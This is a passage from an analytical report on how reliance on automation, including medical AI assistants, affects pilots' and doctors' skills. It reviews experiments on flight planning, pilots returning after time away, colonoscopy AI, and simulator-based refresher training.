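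These two readings are compatible, because following along could work for the few pilots who do it well and fail for airlines that rely on everyone doing it. The correlation is very weak evidence for or against a third claim, that attentive following would not preserve the skill even if pilots managed it, because it shows that errors tended to rise with mind wandering but not how many errors the most attentive pilots made.

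The pilots averaged 1.7 navigation errors, but the correlation of .56 doesn't show how many the attentive pilots made. If the attentive half had averaged 0.2 errors and the inattentive half 3.2, the attentive pilots would have kept nearly all of the skill. If the averages had been 1.2 and 2.2, even the attentive pilots would have made a worrying number of mistakes. Either pattern could produce the same correlation, depending on how much the pilots within each half differed from one another. The paper doesn't list individual pilots' scores or report how often the one pilot who made no errors had been distracted by other thoughts. The probes also couldn't distinguish attentive pilots who were working ahead from those who were only watching.

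## Skill measured over time: flight planning, time away from flying, and doctors using AI

Casner and colleagues tested each of their Boeing 747 pilots only once. Showing that a skill has faded requires testing the same people at least twice, and showing that automation contributed also requires comparing them with people who used less of it. Volz did both in an experiment for her 2018 thesis, though with students instead of pilots.

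### Planning flights by hand and by tablet

Before the experiment, Volz interviewed pilots about how they plan a flight in a small aircraft. They said they let software calculate the exact figures but also make their own rough estimate to check whether the software's answer looks right. They thought beginners should first learn to do the calculations by hand, because beginners tend to accept whatever the software gives them. Until she tested it, Volz's view that calculation and estimation are especially vulnerable to decay was based on these pilots' opinions.

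For the experiment she recruited 59 undergraduates who had never planned a flight and taught them to use an E6-B, a hand-held circular slide rule for navigation and fuel calculations. In one problem, they had to find the heading and ground speed for a course of 300°, an airspeed of 165 knots and a wind of 38 knots from 240°. Because the wind is blowing from ahead and to the left, the pilot has to point the aircraft about 12 degrees left of the course, and its ground speed is about 143 knots. In an easier problem, they had to work out how much fuel an aircraft burning 7.5 gallons an hour would use in 3 hours and 20 minutes (25 gallons).

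Students had to complete a practice test without a mistake before their first session. They attended five sessions, one every two weeks over nine weeks, and solved six problems in each. Only the numbers in the problems changed.

Volz randomly assigned the students to three groups. The manual group used the E6-B every time. The alternating group switched between the E6-B and a tablet that did the calculations. The automation group used the E6-B in the first and last sessions and the tablet in the three between. Students using the tablet followed written instructions so that they wouldn't make mistakes in operating it. The experimenters never told students whether their answers were right, to avoid influencing their skills.

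| Average percentage of problems correct | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual group | 73 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 50 |
| Alternating group | 75 | 90 (tablet) | 45 | 95 (tablet) | 47 |
| Automation group | 78 | 95 (tablet) | 97 (tablet) | 97 (tablet) | 37 |

The automation group's first score is 95 percent in the text of the thesis but 78 percent in its table. The lower figure is probably right, because it fits the average fall of 40 percentage points that Volz reports for that group.

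### What the students lost

All three groups were worse at hand calculation in the last session than in the first. The automation group fell by an average of 40 percentage points and the manual group by 20, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Volz concluded that the results fully supported her prediction that using the tablet would lead to a larger loss.

The final scores give weaker support. In the last session the automation group solved about 2.2 of the six problems and the manual group 3, and this difference was not significant. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each average, were 8 and 6 percentage points:

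standard error of the difference = √(8² + 6²) = 10 points

The 95 percent interval around the 13-point difference extends about 20 points each way, so the true difference could be anything from a 7-point advantage for the automation group to a 33-point advantage for the manual group.

The manual group's results also show that the tablet can't account for all of the automation group's loss. Students who always calculated by hand dropped from 73 to 53 percent in the first two weeks, then stayed near that level. They took the first test with the training fresh in their minds and had forgotten some of it by the second. Volz suspected that the lack of feedback contributed, since a student who began misreading the slide rule could repeat the mistake every two weeks without finding out. In Bainbridge's terms, these students had use without feedback, which kept them from getting much worse but didn't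 restore what they had lost.

The clearest disadvantage of relying on the tablet was in effort and time. After each session, students rated their workload on a NASA questionnaire covering factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. In the last session, the average ratings were 2.6 for the manual group, 3.9 for the alternating group and 5.7 for the automation group. The automation group's rating was significantly higher than either of the others. Its students also took 10 minutes to do the problems, compared with 6.8 for the manual group, also a significant difference. An unaided pilot who can still do the calculation but takes about 50% longer may have a serious problem if the aircraft is about to reach a turn.

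With the tablet, students got at least 90 percent of the problems right, far better than anyone managed by hand after the first session. Same-day results therefore favored the tablet, and the automation group had no sign until the last session that its hand calculation was slipping.

### Whether alternating protected the skill

The alternating group finished at 47 percent, almost level with the manual group, although its students had worked by hand only twice before the last session, compared with four times for the manual group. But its final score was not significantly higher than the automation group's, and its accuracy had not fallen significantly less since the first session. Alternating may have protected accuracy as well as constant hand calculation did, or not at all, so the experiment doesn't establish that pilots benefit from occasionally switching the automation off.

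Alternating seemed to make it easier to return to hand calculation. When the alternating students went back to the E6-B in the third session, after one session with the tablet, they rated their workload at 5.0 and took about 12 minutes. In the fifth session, after another session with the tablet, they rated it at 3.9 and took just under 9 minutes. Volz concluded that the mixture had helped to stop workload from rising. She suggested that the testing effect might explain why the manual and alternating groups lost less, since each session with the E6-B made students recall how to use it.

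None of the groups practised anything like attentive co-flying. The students using the tablet followed instructions for entering figures and read off the result, like a pilot who reads the top of descent from the FMC and moves on. The pilots Volz had interviewed described a more active approach, estimating an answer and comparing it with the software's. A fourth group that did this for every tablet calculation would have tested co-flying directly.

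The experiment also lacked a group that did no flight planning for eight weeks. The results support Volz's conclusion that using the automated aid was not enough to maintain the skill. They don't show that using it was useless, because students who had done no flight planning might have scored even lower than 37 percent.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to airline pilots. The students had learned the method in one training session, while a captain may have used similar methods for years. Thirteen of the 59 students also dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been more motivated or better at arithmetic.

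The thesis is one of three publications by Volz on the subject. Parts of its chapter on the experiment first appeared in a 2016 conference paper she wrote with five colleagues, so the two don't count as separate evidence. Volz and her supervisor, Michael Dorneich, published an article in 2020 that later researchers cite as an early sign that automation may weaken the skills needed to plan flights by hand. The figures here come from the thesis.

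### Airline pilots who had stopped flying

In a study for the FAA, researchers at the avionics manufacturer Honeywell compared three groups of eight airline pilots (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024, *Cognitive Skill Degradation: Phase III*). The first group met the US rules on recent flying, the second had last flown an airliner 6 to 12 months earlier, and the third had last flown one 12 to 24 months earlier. Half of each group flew a simulated Airbus A320, and the other half flew a simulated Boeing 737.

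The pilots flew a single trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, divided into seven parts from reading the flight documents to landing. Each participant acted as the pilot flying, while a pilot working with the researchers did the monitoring and another played the air traffic controller. After each part, an experimenter asked the participants what they had been thinking and why they had acted as they did. The researchers then went through the answers and the video recordings for signs of six thinking skills:

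- collecting information
- integrating it, or putting several pieces together
- estimating
- predicting
- planning
- communicating.

The FMC, autopilot and warnings all worked normally, so the test measured how well pilots manage and check the automation, not how well they perform unaided. A co-flying pilot would be doing many of the tasks anyway, such as working out whether the aircraft will be low enough at the next waypoint.

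Lubold and colleagues concluded that collecting, integrating and estimating seemed to fade more than predicting, planning and communicating. Much of the evidence concerned knowledge of the automation itself. Pilots who had been away for more than a year often knew what they wanted to look up, such as the aircraft's weight or the distance to Los Angeles, but couldn't remember which FMC page it was on. Three of them took off without the flight director on, and two of those three couldn't find its switch when they noticed. Two couldn't recall their usual rules of thumb for checking the fuel. But pilots who had been away still remembered the high ground around Phoenix and the habits of the controllers at Los Angeles.

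Six of the eight pilots who had been away longest went through the route in the FMC only with the other pilot, without checking it themselves. The 737 pilots who had been away took about nine minutes longer on average than current 737 pilots to prepare the cockpit and brief their colleague. There was no significant difference among the A320 pilots, and those who had been away longest read the flight documents slightly faster than the current ones.

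One of the A320 pilots who had forgotten the flight director noticed that the aircraft was slowing when it shouldn't have been, but couldn't work out which automatic mode was responsible. The pilot switched the automation off and flew by hand. In this one case, the pilot's hand flying was more dependable than their knowledge of the automation.

The evidence that estimation had faded comes mainly from the climb. The controller asked the pilots to climb from 28,000 to 32,000 feet within two minutes. That requires 2,000 feet a minute, and the aircraft was climbing at about 1,500. A pilot can climb faster for a while by letting the aircraft slow down, but has to keep checking how much height and time are left. Among the A320 pilots who did this, current pilots adjusted the speed more often than those who had been away for more than a year. The pilots who had been away longest also took 5 to 8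 seconds longer to act on the request. Lubold and colleagues took this as a sign that these pilots were estimating slightly less often. The difference was small, though, and each group had only four A320 pilots. Seven of the 24 pilots, including two current ones, told the controller they couldn't make the climb.

### Mistakes that current pilots also made

The results most relevant to co-flying are those where regular flying made no visible difference. During the cruise, the controller told the pilots to enter a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path aircraft fly while waiting. The chart gave an inbound course of 221° and straight legs of 10 nautical miles. The FMC filled in a different course by default, so the pilots had to correct it.

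Half of the 24 pilots programmed the pattern incorrectly. Errors were as common among current pilots as among those who had been away longest (3 of 8 in each group), and most common in the middle group (6 of 8). Most of the A320 pilots' mistakes involved the course. Four pilots across both aircraft entered the wrong leg length, and one current 737 pilot programmed left turns instead of right.

All 24 appeared to check the pattern by looking at the map display, and some remarked to the other pilot that it looked right. But the pattern has the same racetrack shape even when the course is wrong, so only a comparison with the figures on the chart would have revealed the mistake. Three pilots realised their mistake when the experimenter asked how they had checked.

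These pilots were looking at the display attentively and at the right time, and still accepted a wrong answer. On a real flight, the other pilot would often catch such an error, as the three pilots hoped, but two pilots who judge an answer by how it looks could both miss it.

The descent produced a similar result. The controller told the pilots to slow to 250 knots, which put the aircraft at risk of being too high for the altitude limits ahead. To lose height without speeding up, pilots used the speed brakes, panels on the wings that increase drag. Nine of the 12 A320 pilots extended them as soon as they had to slow down. A smaller share of pilots anticipated that they would need them again later in the descent. Eleven of the 24, including some from each of the three groups, acted before the aircraft displayed a message to add drag, and the other 13 waited for the message.

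Pilots also differed in how they judged whether they would meet the next altitude limit. Ten used the charts as well as the cockpit displays, eight relied on the displays or the FMC, and four worked it out with a rule of thumb. All of them met the limits, so reading the displays was enough on this flight. But the pilots who didn't use a rule of thumb missed a chance to practise estimation while the automation was flying, even though they knew researchers were watching.

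The pilots' plans for the holding pattern suggest that some people follow a flight more actively than others. The controller had told them to expect a 55-minute wait, which would leave them too little fuel to reach their alternate airport. All of them decided how long they were willing to stay. Some set a minimum fuel level and then relaxed, chatted or did other jobs until the aircraft neared it. Others kept looking for better options, such as going back to Phoenix, where they knew the weather was good. Both kinds of pilot appeared in every group.

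### What regular flying seems to protect

Regularly flying with automation seems to preserve the knowledge needed to operate it. Pilots who had not flown for more than a year had trouble finding pages, switches and modes that current pilots used easily. But that knowledge helps little once the automation has failed. Regular flying did not visibly protect two habits that matter more for co-flying, checking an entry against the chart and estimating where the aircraft will be in a few minutes.

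This is weak evidence that those skills fade in pilots who fly with automation because, like Casner and colleagues, the researchers had no earlier scores for the pilots and no comparison group that regularly practised without the automation.

Groups of eight are also too small to show that time away makes no difference. With 3 errors among 8 current pilots, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent. Even a gap as large as 3 of 8 versus 6 of 8 would come up about 31 percent of the time if both groups were equally likely to make the mistake. Lubold and colleagues had calculated that they needed 32 pilots for their statistical tests, and they gave more weight to the interviews and recordings than to the tests.

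The groups differed in other ways that could have hidden or exaggerated an effect. Current pilots had an average age of 58 on the A320 and 48 on the 737, while the groups who had been away averaged 60 to 66. Many of those away had probably retired, since US airline pilots have to stop at 65. Age could have slowed them down, but they also had more experience, averaging over 22,000 flying hours compared with 13,000 to 18,000 for current pilots. Eleven of the 24 pilots flew small aircraft outside their airline work, so some of those away from airline flying may still have been navigating and estimating regularly.

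The study also can't show the effect of following the automation attentively, because nobody observed how closely the current pilots followed it on their ordinary flights. If their minds mostly wandered, their results are weak evidence about pilots who pay attention.

Lubold and colleagues suggest that routine may weaken knowledge. A pilot who always does a task the same way stops having to recall the reasons for each step, and could get confused when the task changes. This idea fits Jacoby's finding about repeated problems. Lubold and colleagues also point out that even some current pilots had trouble finding the fuel and weight in flight documents with an unfamiliar layout. But an unfamiliar layout slows almost anyone down, so this doesn't show that the pilots had lost knowledge.

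### The same pilots five months later

Eleven of the pilots who had been away took a second test after five more months without airline flying. Their first results served as a baseline, but they had already been away for at least six months by then.

Some pilots did get worse. On average, the A320 pilots took 5.6 minutes longer to read the flight documents than they had the first time, and the 737 pilots took 1.2 minutes longer. Several forgot to display terrain or altitude limits that they had displayed the first time. Three had the wrong flap setting but caught it before takeoff. During the descent, four let other tasks distract them from the aircraft's path and had to take extra steps to correct it. One abandoned the landing after realising late that the aircraft wasn't properly set up for it.

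But the first test had also taught them something. Six of the 11 had misprogrammed the holding pattern the first time, and four of those six got it right the second time, probably because the experimenter's questions had drawn their attention to the mistake. The second test therefore measured both forgetting and learning, and nobody can separate the two without also retesting current pilots.

The most direct evidence about estimation from the second test is hard to rely on. This time the controller asked the pilots to climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet in three minutes. Four pilots who had accepted the earlier request turned this one down, saying they didn't want to do the maths. Five accepted, and Lubold and colleagues report that three of them worked out the wrong rate of climb. But the researchers' own calculation is wrong. They give the height difference as 5,000 feet and the required rate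 as 1,666 feet a minute, but the correct figures are 6,000 feet and 2,000 feet a minute. If they scored the pilots' answers against 1,666, they may have counted correct answers as mistakes.

The interviews also showed that pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done. Lubold and colleagues concluded that airlines would have to teach pilots to assess themselves accurately before relying on them to spot their own weaknesses. The overconfidence Gillen found among pilots supports the same conclusion.

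### When the automation makes the judgement

Some psychologists expect AI assistants to erode expertise faster than autopilots do. An autopilot follows rules written by its designers and typically hands control back when conditions go beyond them. An AI assistant for radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, marks suspicious areas and estimates whether they are malignant. Radiologists who leave that judgement to the assistant get less practice at the core of their skill, the part of the job that takes the most thought, and thinking skills seem to fade faster than physical ones.

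The same psychologists expect the loss to go unnoticed. A pilot who hasn't flown for a year may suspect that some skill has gone, but a surgeon who operates successfully every week with an AI assistant's help has no obvious reason to wonder how the operations would have gone without it. Volz's automation group shows how this could happen. Its students got 97 percent of the problems right with automation, then scored 37 percent by hand two weeks later.

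When proponents made this argument in 2024, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. They relied heavily on studies of pilots, including the one by Casner and colleagues, so the missing baseline weakens their prediction too. They also accepted that losing skills would matter little in fields where AI becomes nearly perfect, but they thought medicine was unlikely to be one of them, because doctors keep seeing new diseases and unusual patients.

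*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction on doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The study used records from four centres in Poland that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor moves the camera. After its introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the nineteen doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

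Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

This comparison comes from real work and has the baseline that the pilot studies lack. It is also relevant to co-flying, because a doctor using the AI still steers the camera and looks at the same picture as the software. That is closer to attentive following than anything Volz's students did with the tablet. If the doctors lost skill anyway, following closely did not protect it.

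Critics pointed out that other things may have changed when AI was introduced. The study includes 795 examinations from the three months before and 1,382 from the three months after, some with AI and some without, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired in the later period. Their patients may also have differed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. That gap could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if something had made adenomas rarer or harder to find in all the later examinations.

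Skill atrophy is also an odd explanation for such a quick change. The doctors were highly experienced and still did almost half of their examinations without AI. People who practise a well-learned skill that often shouldn't lose much of it in three months. The doctors may instead have got used to a marker appearing around each growth, and searched the picture less carefully on days without one. Such a change in attention might disappear after a few weeks without the AI. The researchers did not test for this.

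The studies differ in what they can show about change over time:

| Study | Who took the test | What they did meanwhile | Earlier baseline | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volz | 59 students new to flight planning, of whom 46 finished | Planned flights every two weeks by hand, by tablet or by each in turn | Yes, after training | Accuracy by hand fell by 20 points in the manual group and 40 in the automation group, but final scores did not differ significantly |
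| Lubold and colleagues, first test | 24 airline pilots, with the automation working | Flew regularly, or stayed away for 6 to 24 months | No | Pilots away longest had more trouble operating the automation; all groups made errors with the holding pattern |
| Lubold and colleagues, second test | 11 of the pilots who had been away | Stayed away for five more months | Yes, but after at least six months away | Several were slower or forgot settings; four of six corrected their earlier holding error |
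| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors, working without AI | Did colonoscopies with and without AI for three months | Yes, from the three months before AI | Examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent |

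## Practice in simulators and in flight

In the earlier descent example, the pilot worked out 96 miles before looking at the FMC, but still let it fly the descent. With the FMC off, the pilot has to start down using their own figure and deal with the result. Suppose a tailwind the pilot didn't allow for leaves the aircraft at 21,000 feet with 45 miles to the waypoint instead of 51. At three miles per thousand feet, the missing six miles put it 2,000 feet too high. The pilot has to notice this, extend the speed brakes or find another way down, and check a few miles later whether it worked.

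Practice without automation meets Bainbridge's two conditions, use and feedback, more fully than any kind of following along does. But it can exercise steering, thinking or both. A pilot who flies the FMC's route by hand with the map on practises steering while the computer navigates. If the pilot instead navigates by radio beacon and has the autopilot hold each heading, the session exercises thinking. The skills a session preserves therefore depend on which equipment the pilot turns off.

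### What simulators, desktop trainers and aircraft can exercise

A full flight simulator reproduces the cockpit of one type of aircraft, with motion and a view outside. Pilots can use it to practice hand-eye skills, thinking skills and teamwork together. Instructors can make instruments fail, as Casner and colleagues did with the airspeed readings, and let a mistake continue until the pilot sees its consequences.

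A flight training device is simpler, with an instrument panel and controls but usually no motion. A desktop trainer is simpler still and runs flight software on an ordinary computer with a joystick or control yoke. *Effectiveness of Personal Computers to Meet Recency of Experience Requirements* (Taylor, Talleur and colleagues, 2003) reports that desktop trainers were least realistic in their displays, switches, outside view and control feel, but a complete set cost less than $7,000. Poor control feel should matter little to a pilot practising navigation, who mainly needs a chart and instruments that respond correctly.

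A real flight has weather, traffic and controllers who change the plan, but a crew with passengers aboard can't block the airspeed sensors or let an error grow as a training exercise.

### Two practice sessions in six months

Taylor and his co-authors compared these ways of practising with no practice. Talleur, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003) reported the same experiment in a journal article, *Personal Computer Aviation Training Devices*. The 106 participants were instrument-rated pilots with an average of 2,460 flying hours, and all met the legal requirements for recent instrument experience.

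Each pilot first took a proficiency check in a light aircraft, which included an approach by radio beacon, a holding pattern, steep turns and an approach using the instrument landing system, which guides an aircraft down to the runway. The researchers then randomly divided the pilots into four groups, keeping the number who had passed roughly equal in each. Three groups practised in a training device, a desktop trainer or the aircraft, in two sessions of about 1.8 hours held roughly two months apart, and the fourth had no practice. All the pilots agreed to do no other instrument flying. After six months they took a second check in the aircraft.

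| Practice | Passed first check | Passed second check | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training device | 13 of 27 | 19 of 27 | 11 |
| Desktop trainer | 11 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 10 |
| Aircraft | 11 of 26 | 12 of 26 | 7 |
| None | 10 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 6 |

The pass rate on the second check was 28 percentage points higher in the desktop group than in the group without practice. The difference was statistically significant, but the 95 percent interval runs from 3 to 54 points, so the benefit could be slight or very large.

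The aircraft group did only 15 points better than the group without practice, which could easily be chance. Surprisingly, practice in the same aircraft as the test seemed to help least, but the three groups that practised did not differ significantly from one another, so this may also be chance. If the difference is real, perhaps pilots got more repetitions in the devices, where nobody has to fly back to the start of an approach.

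The pilots who passed the first check matter most for skill retention, because they had already shown the skill. In the two groups that used devices, 21 of these 24 pilots passed again, compared with 6 of 10 in the group without practice. A split at least this uneven would occur about 16 percent of the time if practice made no difference. Another 14 pilots in the device groups failed the first check and passed the second, so the sessions probably trained them rather than maintaining their skill.

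Together, the two sessions included holding, course tracking and six instrument approaches, the number that US rules require every six months. Even so, 33 of the 80 pilots who practised failed the second check. Only 45 of the 106 had passed the first one, although all of them were legally current. Few had flown that model of aircraft before, which might explain some of the early failures but is a weaker explanation for those six months later. Meeting the legal minimum evidently doesn't guarantee proficiency.

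The check tested steering and thinking together, so the pass rates don't show which skill the sessions helped. The results for holding patterns, which demand a lot of thinking, hint that the sessions helped thinking. The desktop group improved significantly on holding and on the instrument landing approach, while the group without practice didn't improve significantly on anything. However, with 24 such comparisons, about one would look significant by chance.

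No group spent the six months following automation attentively, so the experiment provides some evidence that practice is better than doing nothing, but little evidence about whether it is better than co-flying.

Another result gives reason for caution about testing pilots only in simulators. Fifty-nine of the participants had been out of date for more than a year and had to pass a check in the training device before joining. Only 22 of them then passed the first check in the aircraft. The gap between simulator and aircraft results would probably be smaller for airline pilots, because an airline's simulator resembles its aircraft much more closely than the training device resembled the test aircraft.

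### Hours on the device and hours in the air

Earlier work on desktop trainers concerned students learning to fly by instruments. Taylor, Lintern and colleagues (1997), in *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices*, an experiment they published in a journal two years later, taught one group each new task on a desktop trainer before the students tried it in the air. Another group learned everything in the aircraft. Researchers express the benefit as a transfer effectiveness ratio:

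ratio = (aircraft hours without the device − aircraft hours with it) ÷ hours on the device

The desktop group needed about four fewer hours in the aircraft, saving 0.15 hours of flying for each hour on the desktop trainer. At that rate, saving four hours takes about 27 hours at the computer. That may still be worthwhile if the computer costs little to run, but it is a poor use of a busy pilot's time.

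The savings were larger when students met a task for the first time than when they reviewed one. But the students had learned the reviewed tasks only recently and had little skill to recover, so refresher training may help a captain who last navigated by beacon ten years ago more than this result suggests.

More time on the desktop trainer didn't always help more. In a 2001 follow-up, some students spent 5, 10 or 15 hours on it before flying. Those with 10 hours needed the fewest attempts in the aircraft on five of the eight tasks, while those with 15 hours needed the fewest on only one. A later comparison, *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of a Flight Training Device (FTD)* (Taylor, Talleur and colleagues, 2005), also found savings for both kinds of device but had too few participants to be convincing.

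### Comparing kinds of refresher

Operators of chemical plants and power stations face the problem Bainbridge described, because they may go months without starting up or shutting down a plant by hand. Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, taught people to start up a simulated plant and compared four refreshers in two experiments with 68 participants each.

In the first experiment, one group practised the procedure again and another had to show that they could do it. Both refreshers helped people keep the skill, but the demonstration took more mental effort. In the second experiment, one group rehearsed the steps symbolically, without working the plant, and another took a test on them. Both helped people retain their knowledge of the procedure.

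The second experiment gives co-flying some support, because a pilot who mentally goes through the next steps is doing something similar to symbolic rehearsal. But the rehearsal was a deliberate exercise with a known procedure, meant to preserve knowledge. A pilot who knows that the next step is to set a new course may still forget to set it while slowing the plane and talking to a controller, as the missed altitudes in the 747 test showed.

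Refreshers may not need to be long. In a 2022 review of research on skill decay in high-risk industries, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum reported that even minor refreshers have an effect. They found that feedback during initial training helps people learn and retain a complex thinking skill. People with more experience, motivation and cognitive ability also tended to keep their skills longer.

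*What should I do now?* describes a short virtual-reality refresher for 24 trainee chemical technicians, who then made fewer errors and responded faster in simulated emergencies. Because they were trainees, the result doesn't show how well such a refresher would work for people with a long-established skill.

### Emergencies without the script

Regular practice can still leave pilots unprepared if it always takes the same form. Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams showed this in 2013 with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The emergencies were a stall, an engine failure and wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, according to Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert, in *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?*

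All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they did in airline training. But they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release about the experiment.

The pilots remembered what to do, since they did it perfectly when they knew what was coming, but they had trouble recognising when to do it. Geven said in the release that recognition has to be learned and that typical drills leave it out. That may be why recurrent practice with puzzling instruments hadn't helped the pilots in the 2014 test.

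The result makes it harder to judge any training programme, because a pilot who practises the same beacon approach every six months may fly it without error and still be lost on a different one. Casner's advice was to "change it up and sometimes take them by surprise." However, an unfamiliar form of an emergency may be harder for anyone, so the experiment alone doesn't show that varied training would have helped.

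A later experiment compared the two kinds of training directly. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft that most of them did not know well. Ten of them flew 14 short runs that mixed the kinds of failure and varied details such as when the failure came, which engine lost power and the wind direction. These pilots had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong the first time each kind of failure came up in a block. The other ten practised similar failures in long series of near-identical exercises and knew in advance what would fail.

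The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify the failures during training. Afterwards, all the pilots took off from a new airport and, without warning, gradually lost power in one engine and then most of the rudder's effect. They also had to find a way to land the damaged aircraft, which the training hadn't covered. The pilots with varied practice understood and coped with the problems better.

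In a separate surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, the two groups did not differ significantly. With ten pilots in each group, the test could have missed a modest difference, but the varied training may also have taught pilots more about engines and rudders without making them better at diagnosing faults in general. An airline that wants pilots to cope with false instrument readings should probably train them on a variety of such readings rather than rely on engine failures.

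All the testing took place in the same session as the practice, so the experiment shows that variation helps pilots adapt what they have just learned. No one has tested whether variation also helps pilots keep the skill for six months.

Training can't cover every unfamiliar event. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a 2022 review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue that no one can write a response for every state an advanced aircraft can be in, because the number of states keeps growing. Pilots therefore need some ability to solve problems that no checklist covers.

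Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert acknowledge that if every pilot flies the same predictable scenario, examiners can grade them all by the same standard. An airline could keep that scenario for graded checks and vary the practice sessions in between, when nobody's licence depends on the result.

### How long to leave between sessions

The best interval between practice sessions for keeping a thinking skill sharp is unknown. In the 1971 experiment, trainees had lost a lot of procedural skill after four months. In the 2003 experiment, pilots who practised roughly every two months did better than those who never practised, but Taylor and his co-authors tried only one schedule, so practising every four months might have worked just as well.

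Leonidov tries to calculate how often pilots should practise, using an exponential forgetting curve:

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × e^(−λ*t*)

*R*(0) is the pilot's skill at the start, *R*(*t*) is the skill that remains after *t* months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov assumes that thinking skills decline by about 30 percent in four months, which makes λ equal to −ln(0.7) ÷ 4, or 0.089. He wants pilots to keep at least 80 percent of their skill. They would fall to that level without practice after −ln(0.8) ÷ 0.089, or 2.5 months.

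The answer is reliable only if the 30 percent figure is correct. Leonidov attributes it to Casner and colleagues, but they tested each pilot once, so they could not have measured a decline over four months. If the true loss were 15 percent, the same formula would give five and a half months between sessions. A single rate for all pilots is also unrealistic, since people who learned a skill thoroughly keep more of it.

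The formula treats practice as restoring a fixed skill, so the benefits of varied practice are hard to include. Two sessions on different approaches may leave a pilot better prepared than four on the same one. Until someone compares schedules, an airline would do better to test its pilots at intervals and give them more practice if their skills decline.

### A programme for one skill

Keeping track of an approach without the FMC or map is a good skill to start with, because nearly all the pilots in the 747 test had trouble with it. The programme below combines the findings so far with some guesses.

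Every two months, the pilot spends half an hour on a desktop trainer and flies two approaches by radio beacon. The FMC and map are off, but the simulated autopilot still holds the heading and altitude the pilot selects. The pilot can then concentrate on the chart, and a missed step is harder to attribute to the effort of steering. Once or twice a year, the pilot repeats the exercise in a full simulator with a colleague and flies part of it by hand.

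Suppose the chart puts the missed approach point five miles past the beacon. At 150 knots in still air, the aircraft gets there in two minutes. On the second approach, a 20-knot headwind cuts its groundspeed to 130 knots, so it takes about 2 minutes and 18 seconds. A pilot who still times two minutes will announce the point two thirds of a mile early. After landing or climbing away, the pilot sees the aircraft's track drawn over the chart, with the announced and correct points marked.

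The next session uses a different airport, where the beacon is beside the runway and marks the missed approach point. In another session, the controller changes the altitude late in the approach, or a beacon stops transmitting. Pilots don't know beforehand which approaches will end in a landing. Without these changes, they could repeat one set of numbers from memory, as Jacoby found people do with familiar problems.

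| Choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Navigate by beacon without the FMC or map | Most of the 747 pilots made errors at this, and none still practised it |
| Keep the autopilot on in desktop sessions | A guess, to concentrate practice on the thinking |
| Use a desktop trainer | Some evidence from the 2003 experiment with instrument-rated pilots |
| Practise every two months | A similar schedule helped those pilots, but nobody compared it with others |
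| Limit sessions to half an hour | A guess; the sessions in that experiment lasted 1.8 hours |
| Vary the approach and spring surprises | Some evidence, from tests on the same day as training |
| Show the pilot's track afterwards | Feedback helps people learn; its effect on an old skill is less certain |

To find out whether the programme works, the airline needs to test pilots before it starts and again after six and twelve months. Each test should use an airport where the pilot hasn't practised, give no advance notice of the scenario, and record missed steps and the time taken. Pilots should first get a few minutes to settle into the flight, so that the test measures their skill and not how startled they are.

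Half the pilots could start six months later and serve as a comparison group until then. Both groups should take the same tests, because taking a test is also practice. Some of the Honeywell participants, for example, corrected their earlier mistakes. A third group could use active monitoring on its ordinary flights, to compare co-flying with practice.

The groups would have to be larger than in most pilot studies. If the pass rates resembled the 59 percent and 31 percent of the desktop group and the group without practice in the 2003 experiment, the number needed in each group would be:

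*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.31 × 0.69) ÷ (0.59 − 0.31)² ≈ 46

That gives an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference between two groups. A large airline could manage this, but a research team recruiting volunteers one at a time would struggle.

### What regulators require and recommend

Regulators have mostly focused on hand flying. In 2013, according to Leonidov, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that every pilot's recurrent training include manual flying exercises and encouraged pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when practical. The FAA gave similar advice that year, and in 2017 it recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical. In 2019, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, warned that automation had left pilots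 with too little manual practice.

The FAA's 2022 circular on managing the flight path, AC 120-123, does the most to address pilots' thinking, because it covers cognitive skills as well as handling. But the circular is only advisory, and its main remedy is more manual flying. A pilot who follows this advice by hand-flying an approach with the map and flight director on gets little practice in working out where the aircraft is.

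The binding rules require less. Leonidov, writing in December 2025, reports that US and European airline pilots must pass proficiency checks at least once a year. Since 2019 they have also had to train in preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft pitches or banks far beyond its normal range. He found no requirement to practise manual flying more often than the annual checks, and no consistent practice of assessing it separately from managing the automation. The rules he describes set no interval for navigating or planning a descent without the FMC.

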